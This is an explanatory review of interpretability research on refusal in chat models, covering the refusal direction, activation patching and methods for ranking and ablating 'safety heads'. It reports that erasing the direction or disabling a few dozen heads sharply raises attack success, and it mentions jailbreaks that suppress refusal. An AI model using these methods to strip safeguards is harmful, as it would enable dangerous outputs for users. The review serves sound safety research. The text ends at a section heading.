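# Finding the attention heads behind refusal and tracing their circuits with sparse autoencoder features

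## Refusal, attention heads and sparse features: the background

Refusal is the behaviour in which a chat model declines a request, usually because its developer considers the request harmful. For example, if a user asks how to build a bomb, the model answers with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The model learns this behaviour in training rather than from a rule written by a programmer. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation those weights carry out. Refusal is a good subject for this research because safety depends on it and because it is usually easy to recognise in the model's reply.

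Much of the research on refusal concerns attention heads. An attention head is a small unit inside the model that picks out earlier words in the text and copies transformed information from them to the current position. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a much-studied open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*), or 1,024 heads in total. Researchers want to know which heads contribute to refusal and how those heads connect. One head often does several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret, so some researchers also use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into finer pieces.

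### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, a list of up to several thousand numbers or more, and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. At the end of the network the vector at each position is therefore a plain sum:

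$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output}) + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} (\text{MLP output})$$

Each token enters the model as a vector called an embedding. Each layer contains a group of attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the resulting vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

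Because the stream is a sum, we can ask what one head contributed to it. But heads and MLP layers compute their outputs as nonlinear functions of what is already in the stream, so changing an early term also changes many later ones. A head's total effect on an output can therefore differ greatly from its direct contribution.

The work of a single head separates into two parts. The first determines where the head attends. The head multiplies the vector at the current position by a query matrix $W_Q$ and the vector at each earlier position by a key matrix $W_K$, and takes the dot product of the results. Over all positions at once, this gives the attention pattern:

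$$A = \text{softmax}\left(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x\right)$$

The softmax function turns the raw scores for one position into positive weights that add up to one. (Working models also divide the scores by a constant and block attention to later tokens.) This part of the head is the QK circuit. The OV circuit determines what the head passes on from the tokens it attends to. A value matrix $W_V$ extracts information from each source token, and an output matrix $W_O$ writes it into the stream at the current position $i$:

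$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

An attention map alone doesn't show what a head's OV circuit extracts from a token. Suppose that, at the last token before the reply, a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the word "bomb" and spreads the other 0.3 over the rest of the prompt. Its OV circuit might extract a signal of harm from "bomb", or only the fact that the word is a singular noun.

Elhage and colleagues found that the split between QK and OV circuits causes errors in small models. For example, a single head can raise the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit responds to "keep" by raising the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's choice of endings doesn't depend on the preposition, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

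Attention heads in different layers can combine. An earlier head's output changes where a later head attends if it enters that head's queries or keys, and changes what the later head passes on if it enters the values. Elhage and colleagues worked this out for models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they called their limited progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work. A chat model with 32 layers and an MLP in each has far more paths from input to output, so anyone tracing refusal has to decide which to ignore.

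### How post-training produces refusal

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. If some of the prompts are harmful and their answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier findings that a training set with about 5% refusal examples is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

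Developers usually add a second stage that rewards good answers or trains on comparisons between better and worse ones. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open base models in several ways and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered harmfully. For Llama-3.1-8B on one standard set of harmful prompts, the rate was 65.5% in the base model, 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after preference optimisation, which uses pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Both trained models also refused more harmless prompts that look dangerous, so whatever mechanism these methods install reacts to more than actual harm. The refusal rate on those prompts was 6.0% in the base model, 59.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 34.4% after preference optimisation.

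Language models can refuse harmful requests even before post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In two of the models, post-training strengthened a refusal mechanism that was already there. In a third, LLaMA 1 7B, the evidence was against this. That model's pretraining data predate ChatGPT, so they can't contain its replies, but the pretraining text of newer base models may include refusals written by earlier chatbots.

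*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its refusal training between o3 and GPT-5. The older training taught the model to comply or refuse according to the intent a prompt implied, which made it brittle. o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused when asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious words. For GPT-5, the reward in the second stage of training is the product of the answer's safety and helpfulness scores, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still get a substantial one. Most research on refusal circuits concerns smaller open models with a sharper boundary between complying and refusing, so its findings may not carry over to models trained the newer way.

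### The refusal direction

Much of the head-level work relies on a simple quantity that Arditi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They ran a chat model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and averaged within each set. The refusal direction at layer $l$ is the difference between the two averages:

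$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

For example, in a toy model with only two numbers in its stream, two harmful prompts might give the vectors (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average (4, 3), and two harmless prompts might give (0, 0) and (2, −2), which average (1, −1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of a prompt's vector with this unit vector, called the projection onto the direction, measures how strongly the prompt expresses the direction. The harmful prompts score 4.6 and 5.0, and the harmless ones score 0 and −0.4, a wider separation than either coordinate gives alone. The arithmetic is the same in a real stream, which has thousands of coordinates. Each layer gives its own direction, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best on a separate set of harmful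 prompts.

The direction depends on which prompts are compared. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in whether the model refuses them, but also in topic, vocabulary and actual danger, and subtracting their averages captures all of these differences. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the average over prompts that the model did not refuse from the average over prompts that it did. The result is closer to the model's decision to refuse, though the refused prompts are presumably also more alarming. Arditi and colleagues called their direction the refusal direction for convenience and acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could interpret.

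Later work suggests that a single direction doesn't fully describe refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two of the main results. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, measured at the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, measured at the tokens just after it. They showed that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals over missing ability or unclear requests. The single direction is best treated as a useful summary of one common kind of refusal in one set of prompts.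 Because it mixes harm with refusal, a ranking of attention heads based on it mixes them too.

### From correlation to cause

Measuring a head's activity isn't enough to establish that it helps cause refusal. Its output may differ sharply between harmful and harmless prompts only because it carries information that accompanies harm, such as the presence of violent vocabulary, which no later component uses in the refusal decision.

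Arditi and colleagues describe a 2023 result from Zou and colleagues, who extracted a harmfulness direction from the model Vicuna 13B. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy. When the researchers appended jailbreak text to the harmful prompts, the model refused less often, but the direction separated the prompts about as well as before. It therefore tracked harm and did not predict refusal. Adding it to the residual stream on harmless prompts still raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points, so a direction can have some causal influence on refusal without being a good guide to whether the model will refuse.

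Showing that a component causes refusal requires an intervention. Ablation removes or neutralises the component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average over many prompts, so that researchers can see what changes. If refusals disappear while the model otherwise works normally, the component mattered for refusal. Damage to the model is easy to overlook, because an automatic judge may misclassify the muddled text that a damaged model produces. A null result is also ambiguous, because another head may do the same job, in which case removing either one alone changes little.

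Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt, instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a lamp, and stores the activations. The researcher then reruns the lamp prompt, replacing one head's output with the stored output from the bomb prompt. If the model now refuses to explain lamps, that output was enough to cause the refusal in that setting. Patching the head's output from the lamp prompt into the bomb prompt tests whether the refusal needed the original output. An advantage of patching is that it inserts values the model really produces, whereas a zero may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Exact patching requires a separate run for every component, so researchers often begin with attribution patching, a fast approximation,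 and check only the leading candidates exactly.

The same logic applies to directions. Arditi and colleagues tested models on 100 harmful instructions with the refusal direction erased from the residual stream, and on 128 harmless ones with the direction added. Erasing it blocked refusal and adding it induced refusal, in open models from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, saying this would be unethical. Adding the direction is arguably the more independent test. The researchers had selected the direction for how well removing it blocked refusal, which partly guaranteed that the removal test would succeed, but they had not considered how well adding it induced refusal.

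A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections among them, that together account for a behaviour. A list of twenty heads whose removal reduces refusal is not yet a circuit, because it does not show which heads pass information to which others, or whether the decisive computation happens in the MLP layers between them.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A correct circuit made of whole attention heads might explain little if nobody can say what each head computes. Neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer, are no easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its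 own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo the mixing. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. An encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a list of numbers $f_i(x)$, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$ from a learned dictionary, plus a constant $b$. What the rebuilt vector misses is the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$:

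$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each dictionary direction is a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is on a given token. Training penalises both the squared reconstruction error and the sum of the activations.

In the two-dimensional stream, suppose the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector to explain is (3.1, 3.9). The first two features can rebuild it exactly, with activations of 3.1 and 3.9, which sum to 7.0. The third alone comes close, since an activation of 5 gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.02. Unless the penalty on activations is very weak, the second solution has the lower loss, so one active feature replaces two and leaves a small error. The dictionary also has more directions than the stream has dimensions, and in real SAEs the ratio can be much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of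 between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

Researchers label a feature mostly by reading the passages on which it is most active. Such a label rests on correlation, so Bricken and colleagues also asked that the feature's effects on later computation match the label. They left open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

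In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model, and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. If the heads of chat models are similar, a head that contributes to refusal probably does other things too, and ablating it removes all of its roles at once. Sparse autoencoder features offer a way to separate the part of its output related to refusal. Reconstruction error limits what these features can show, because information the autoencoder misses may still affect whether the model refuses.

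### From a circuit to a direction and back

The researchers found the refusal direction while looking for the refusal circuit. Two of them had already patched attention heads in Llama-2 in 2023. In the project that followed, the team applied activation patching, attribution patching and a related method that follows individual paths between components. Arditi and colleagues report that this gave them "the rough outlines of a circuit" but little insight into refusal, and they moved from studying components to studying features of the residual stream. The project's supervisor later described the single direction as a fallback idea, built from partial results of the circuit work.

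They tentatively explained the disappointing results by noting that fine-tuning seemed to change a model's weights only slightly and to adjust existing circuits rather than create new ones. Since they took refusal to arise only in fine-tuning, there might be no dedicated refusal circuit to find. But base models also refuse, which undercuts part of this argument. If pretraining already supplies some of the mechanism, a circuit could exist before safety training. The failure to find one may have been due as much to the methods of early 2024 as to the nature of refusal.

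Arditi and colleagues wrote that they still did not understand how the model computes the refusal direction from harmful text or how later layers turn it into a refusal. They suggested using circuits of sparse features to study the first problem. Researchers also returned to attention heads, now using the direction as a guide. Huang and colleagues score each head by how far its output projects onto the direction, then ablate the highest scorers. Nguyen and colleagues use the direction to compare training methods, and they again patch layers, heads and MLPs to find which have a causal effect.

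## Ranking heads by patching, projection and removal

Ranking the 1,024 heads of a model like Llama-2-7B-Chat gives researchers a short list to study one by one. For refusal, they have mostly scored heads in three ways. They patch a head's output from a harmful prompt into a harmless one, project the output onto the refusal direction, or disable the head and measure how the model changes. These scores measure different things and often rank different heads highest.

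### Patching single heads

In 2023, two members of the team that later found the refusal direction searched Llama-2-7B-Chat for refusal heads by activation patching. All their prompts had the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with 16 harmful objects, such as a bomb or a gun, and 16 harmless ones, such as a pie or a teddy bear. Since only the object varied, the two sets differed in little besides harm. To measure refusal without generating a whole reply, the researchers used the logits at the last token of the prompt:

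$$\text{refusal score} = \text{logit}(\text{"Sorry"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"Sure"})$$

This score cleanly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The researchers first patched the whole residual stream, one layer and one token position at a time, from a harmful run into a harmless one. Unsurprisingly, patching the object's position in early layers in effect turned "pie" into "bomb", and patching the last position in late layers copied over a decision the model had already made. But patching a bracket in the marker that closes the user's turn also raised the refusal score, in layers 5 to 15, although a bracket has no obvious connection with harm. When they patched that position at layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie but still called it a pie. So the model seems to represent the task separately from whether the task is harmful.

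Most of the signal at the bracket came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. The researchers patched each of these heads alone and kept the six that scored above 0.005, a low threshold if a score of 1 meant full recovery of refusal, as it did for the residual stream. When they patched only these six heads, the model agreed to help with the pie but warned that it couldn't give a recipe with illegal ingredients such as drugs. When they doubled the six heads' outputs, the model refused outright to explain how to make a teddy bear, saying that creating a living being is a delicate process.

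This is evidence that the six heads can push the model towards refusal, but because the researchers never removed them, it doesn't show that the model needs them to refuse a real harmful request. The heads' outputs had to be doubled to get a clear refusal, which also suggests that other components normally contribute. Four of the heads turned up again under every other prompt template the researchers tried, but all the prompts concerned dangerous objects, and other kinds of refusal might depend on other heads.

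Researchers usually rank all the heads in a large model with attribution patching, which is faster than exact patching. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares the two methods in Llama-3.1-70B on a pattern task unrelated to safety. Their top 20 heads overlapped by 95% and their top 150 by 91%, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. If refusal is similar, attribution patching gives a good shortlist, but a head's exact rank below that means little.

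### Projecting outputs onto the refusal direction

Projection takes much less compute than patching. The residual stream is a sum, so one run of the model on a prompt gives every head's contribution as a separate term. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues projected each component's output onto the refusal direction and selected the eight heads with the highest projections on harmful instructions.

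Huang and colleagues turned the idea into a ranking method, which they call Refusal Direction-Guided Safety Head Ablation, or RDSHA. The inputs are a refusal direction $r$ and a harmful prompt $p$. The score of head $h$ is the length of its output's projection onto the direction, measured at the last token:

$$s_h^{(p)} = \frac{|O_h^{(p)} \cdot r|}{\|r\|}$$

They rank the heads afresh for every prompt, silence the top $n$, and let a judge model decide whether the resulting reply is harmful.

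The absolute value in this formula matters. In the toy model from the previous section, the refusal direction was (3, 4), with length 5. Three heads might write the following outputs:

| Head | Output | Dot product with (3, 4) | Signed projection | RDSHA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B | (−2, −1) | −10 | −2 | 2 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If head A pushes the residual stream towards refusal and head B pushes it equally hard in the opposite direction, they can tie for first place in a ranking that ignores sign. Removing A should make refusal less likely, while removing B should make it more likely. Removing both would leave the total projection unchanged, apart from any effect on later layers.

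Heads like B exist in real models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how much each head in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct writes along the refusal direction, keeping the sign. Nine of the ten strongest writers push towards refusal, led by a head at +0.742, and one pushes against it, at −0.130. Such heads matter more in some reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, also kept the sign when they scored heads with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts refusal from the model's activations. They found a small group of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lower the refusal score just before the answer begins. An unsigned score would list these heads as safety-critical, but removing a small set of them made the models refuse more and cut attack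 success to below 10%.

In the models that Huang and colleagues tested, removing the top heads mostly made replies more harmful, so most of those heads presumably do write towards refusal. But the score also uses only harmful prompts, so a head that writes the same amount along the direction on every prompt ranks high even though it doesn't help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Some architectures also rescale the attention output before adding it to the stream. In one of these, OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that leaving the rescaling out of the calculation overestimates the heads' combined contribution about threefold.

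Huang and colleagues ran RDSHA on 50 harmful prompts in four open chat models. In Llama-2, the top-ranked heads were mainly in the middle to upper layers, and a few heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked near the top for every prompt. Silencing a moderate number of heads made harmful replies much more common. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused a request about poisoning someone but complied after the researchers silenced 50 heads.

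Fifty heads are about 5% of the model's 1,024, so the phrase "just a few attention heads" in the paper's title somewhat understates the number. The signal is even more spread out in OLMo-3. By Reblitz-Richardson's measure of how specifically each head writes to the refusal direction, the strongest head accounts for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLP layers also supply 38% of what the model writes along the direction at the point of decision, which a ranking of heads leaves out.

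### Disabling heads and measuring the change

Neither patching into harmless prompts nor projection shows what happens to real refusals when a head stops working. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, measured this more directly. Their Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, compares the model's output distribution for a harmful query $q$ with and without head $h$:

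$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{KL}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the full model and $\theta \setminus h$ for the model with the head disabled. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token $v$ it takes the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, weights it by the first probability, and adds up the results:

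$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It doesn't record which tokens gained and which lost. Suppose a reply can open in only three ways, and the model starts with the probabilities in the first row:

| | "Sorry" | "No" | "Sure" | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Head D disabled | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.46 |
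| Head E disabled | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.46 |

Heads D and E get the same score, but removing D changes only the wording of refusals and leaves the refusal rate at 90%, while removing E lowers the rate from 90% to 20%.

Zhou and colleagues justify the measure by noting that refusals to different harmful queries are very alike and that disabling most heads changes little, so any departure from the usual refusal distribution suggests a move towards compliance. This assumption is reasonable for a first filter, but the score doesn't measure whether it holds. *SafeSeek* (2026) restates Ships as the drop in the probability of a refusal, counted as zero if the probability rises. By this definition, head D scores 0 and head E scores 0.7. This seems to me a better measure of safety, but the original results used the earlier one.

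In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues disabled whichever head had the highest Ships score for each query. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, average attack success rose from 0.04 to 0.64, although one head holds only about 0.006% of the model's parameters. In Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama-2, it rose from 0.27 to 0.55. The prompts used a bare query-and-answer layout instead of Llama-2's chat format. With the official format and system prompt, attack success rose from 0 to a little over 0.3, so the layout accounts for part of the 0.64.

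A head chosen anew for each query might matter only for that query. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a version of Ships for a whole dataset:

1. They run the model on all the harmful queries and stack the top-layer activations into a matrix, with one row per query.
2. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives its main patterns of variation, in order of strength. They keep the first few.
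3. They disable one head and repeat both steps.
4. They compute the principal angles between the two sets of patterns and add them up.

Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces with more dimensions. If only one pattern is kept, and removing a head changes it from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine of the angle is 0.8 and the head's score is about 0.64 radians. If removing a head leaves the patterns unchanged, it scores 0. Like the KL divergence, the angle has no sign. The calculation also uses no harmless queries or refusal direction, so it can't distinguish safety-related changes from others.

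Heads may also work in groups. The Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm, or Sahara, searches for such a group greedily. It starts with an empty set, and in each round it tries adding each remaining head and keeps the one that gives the enlarged set the highest dataset-level score. It usually runs for no more than five rounds. Finding three heads among 1,024 takes 3,069 evaluations, while testing every possible trio would take about 178 million. However, a greedy search can miss heads that compensate for each other's removal, since neither may score high enough alone to enter the set.

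The method takes little compute because none of these scores requires the model to write a full reply. Zhou and colleagues put it at about 6 GPU hours, compared with roughly 850 for methods that generate up to 128 tokens after disabling each head. The larger figure is an estimate from partial runs.

### Flattening attention or shrinking the output

Zhou and colleagues disable a head in one of two ways. They either flatten its attention, by scaling its query or key matrix almost to zero, or shrink its output, by scaling its value matrix almost to zero. Shrinking is practically the same as the usual method of setting a head's output to zero. With flattening, the head still produces output but attends equally to every token it can see.

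Take a head at the third token of "make a bomb", and suppose that each token's contribution is a single number along the refusal direction:

| | "make" | "a" | "bomb" | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution if fully attended | −4 | 0 | 3 | |
| Normal attention | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Flattened attention | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −0.33 |
| Normal attention, output shrunk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | about 0 |

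Shrinking removes the head's output, while flattening replaces it with a different one, which in this example points slightly away from refusal. Later layers then process the replacement as they would the head's ordinary output.

The choice makes a large difference in Llama-2. The next table shows the average rise in attack success on two standard sets of harmful prompts, across runs with one to five heads disabled.

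| Model | How heads were chosen | Prompts | Flattening | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | For the dataset | Malicious Instruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| | | JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| | For each query | Malicious Instruct | +0.46 | +0.22 |
| | | JailbreakBench | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Vicuna-7B | For the dataset | Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| | | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |
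| | For each query | Malicious Instruct | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| | | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.10 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by extracting crucial information from the prompt. Flattening stops a head from picking out the harmful words, so the model no longer detects them. They attribute the weak effect of shrinking to redundancy, since other parts of the model may make up for a missing output.

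Flattening may do more damage than deletion because it feeds an unusual average of the whole prompt into the layers above, rather than because it blocks a signal of harm. If a head simply passed on such a signal, deleting its output should weaken refusal too, unless another component compensates. This matters especially for the head with the strongest effect in Llama-2, which is in layer 2, so nearly the whole network processes its output. If this explanation is right, the experiment would show that refusal is sensitive to a disturbance at this head, without showing that the head normally detects harm.

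In Llama-2, the ten heads that score highest under flattening also hardly overlap with the ten that score highest under shrinking. The flattening group is fairly stable across datasets, while the shrinking group varies. So the table apparently compares different heads as well as different ways of disabling them. Applying both methods to the same few heads, and adding a third that replaces each head's output with its average over many prompts, would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the choice of heads. In Vicuna, shrinking did slightly better than flattening on Malicious Instruct when the heads were chosen for that dataset, which is a further reason for caution.

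### Are the top heads really safety heads?

Results from Zhou and colleagues support the worry that Ships counts any change as a safety effect. When they used shrinking, the dataset-level search still returned the heads that most altered Llama-2's internal patterns when disabled. Yet disabling them raised attack success by 0.02 on one dataset and not at all on the other. A head can therefore score highly without affecting refusal, so it needs a behavioural test before being called a safety head.

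Zhou and colleagues ran such a test for flattening. They flattened each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads individually and measured attack success on two datasets. Flattening most heads barely changed attack success, and the few heads that did have an effect were the same on both datasets. This is the best evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on the Ships score, and the many heads without an effect serve as a control for the general disturbance that flattening causes.

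The scan also helps with a second problem, which is that the experiment behind the 0.64 figure uses the same queries to choose heads and to score the result. For each query, it selects one of 1,024 heads because disabling that head changed the model's response to the query. Choosing heads this way could exaggerate how much any one head matters. But in Llama-2, flattening a single head fixed for the whole dataset did about as well, raising attack success by 0.63 on Malicious Instruct and 0.58 on JailbreakBench, compared with 0.66 and 0.62 for heads chosen query by query. The same heads matter on both datasets, so each dataset is an informal check on the other.

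For RDSHA, Huang and colleagues argue that it is acceptable for the prompts used to compute the refusal direction to overlap with the test prompts, because the method identifies the critical heads for each prompt independently. They see it as a shortcut for an exhaustive search over sets of heads, prompt by prompt. This is a fair defence of the claim that each prompt has some set of 50 heads whose removal stops the refusal, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that one small set of heads is responsible for the model's safety. The recurrence of certain heads in layers 12 and 16 is some evidence for the stronger claim, but a direct test would fix the set in advance and silence it on new prompts. It would also silence the same number of random heads, a comparison that Huang and colleagues don't describe.

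Other researchers have used stricter designs. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* ranks heads on one set of multiple-choice questions and removes them on another. Its heads concern the choice of answer letter, but the design would suit refusal equally well. It tries replacing head outputs with zero and with their average, and compares the results with those for random heads from the same layers. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, worked with whole attention and MLP layers. They computed the refusal direction on 256 harmful prompts, chose the components on another 463 and reported results on a further 512. They erased only the part of each component's output that lay along the refusal direction.

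Between 28% and 48% of the components before the chosen layer were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of erasing the direction from the stream. When Siu and colleagues tried the components they had left out, attack success was only 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini. It still reached 17.8% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the latter two models store part of the signal redundantly. Even 28% of the components is far more than three heads, though the units differ, since a whole layer may matter because of a single head in it.

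### When the model breaks

A damaged model can stop refusing without starting to comply, and this distorts attack success rates in both directions. Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as a successful attack if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so garbled text counted as a success. After inspecting the outputs by hand, they lengthened the list and added filters that count highly repetitive or very short replies as failures. Attack success then peaked at about three disabled heads. It fell as they disabled more because the model increasingly produced nonsense, so the fall doesn't mean the model became safer.

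Huang and colleagues used a judge model, Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content instead of missing refusal phrases, so garbled text is more likely to count as safe. The share of Qwen-7B-Chat's replies in which it said it wasn't sure what the user meant rose from 0% with 50 heads silenced to 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. The researchers attribute this to confusion in the model and not to recovered safety. They stopped at around 200 heads, where replies in general became too short or incoherent to judge. Attack success is therefore much easier to interpret at 50 heads than at 150.

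*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sets a tougher standard. An intervention counts only if the model moves from refusing harmful requests to answering them coherently, without similar damage to its replies to harmless ones. In a search through Qwen2.5-1.5B, no single head or layer was necessary for refusal. Disabling many attention layers together removed the refusal phrases, but the model then produced the same garbage for harmful and harmless prompts. Phrase matching would have scored this as a complete success. The search covered one small model and did not test MLP layers or sparse features, so it doesn't contradict the results for Llama-2. It does show that a small set of critical heads can't be expected in every chat model.

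Zhou and colleagues checked that Llama-2 still worked after they disabled safety heads by running it on five standard benchmarks of reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge. Scores fell only a little, and under flattening they were typically higher than after two established methods of pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. Replacing the safety head with the average of all heads led to a similar conclusion. These results rule out a general collapse, but the benchmarks call for a short answer or a choice between options, so they could miss damage that appears only in longer replies. A better check would have people or a strong judge model rate full answers to harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

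### Why the rankings disagree

The three methods place the important heads in different parts of the network, and variants of these methods give other results. *ASGuard* (2025) reruns Sahara with its default settings on newer models. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studies models that can skip their reasoning, which leaves an empty reasoning section before the answer. It selects the heads that attend strongly to that section on harmful prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) ranks heads by how well their OV circuits align with a direction shared by safety refusals and refusals over missing knowledge.

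| Test | What the score measures | Where the top heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, 2023 | Refusal restored on harmless prompts by one head at one token | Layers 5 to 10 of 32 |
| RDSHA | Direct output along the refusal direction at the last token | Middle to upper layers |
| Sahara | Change in top-layer activations when a head is disabled | Mainly early layers in the original work; early and late in *ASGuard* |
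| Attention to empty reasoning | How strongly a head attends to the empty section | Mostly lower layers |
| OV alignment | Match between a head's OV output and the shared direction | Last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen; 12% to 60% of the way up in Gemma |

Some of this disagreement is expected. Projection measures only what a head writes directly at one position. An early head can have no projection there and still be essential, because later heads read what it wrote. Disabling the early head captures that indirect effect. A late head may write strongly along the refusal direction but seem unimportant when disabled, because other components compensate. Siu and colleagues describe this problem in their own search, where removing one component could substantially change the apparent role of others. Position also matters, because the 2023 experiment patched a bracket before the end of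 the prompt, whereas RDSHA reads only the last token.

The last two tests in the table compare the selected heads with random heads, but neither comparison measures the model's behaviour. In *When Thinking Backfires*, removing the selected heads lowered a probe's refusal score more than removing random ones. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis*, removing the top five heads reduced the projection onto the shared direction more than removing random heads did, in all three models. The second result partly follows from the method, because the ranking selected those heads for their alignment with the same direction. The paper therefore doesn't claim to have found a complete causal circuit.

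Averaging over a dataset also hides some heads. In *ASGuard*, the heads Sahara selects are often ones that are active whether a jailbreak succeeds or fails. They seldom include the heads that are active only under an attack that rewrites a request in the past tense. A ranking built on plain harmful requests may therefore be a poor guide to which heads matter when someone disguises the request.

The disagreement may also arise because different heads have different roles. In *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, Chu, Sun and Weng look separately for detection heads, which respond strongly to harmful prompts, and refusal heads, which make the model more likely to decline. If detection happens mostly in early layers and refusal in later ones, a removal test that favours early heads and a projection test that favours later heads could be finding different parts of the same circuit. A ranking can't settle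 this because it scores each head without recording which other heads it reads from.

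## From ranked heads to an ordered circuit

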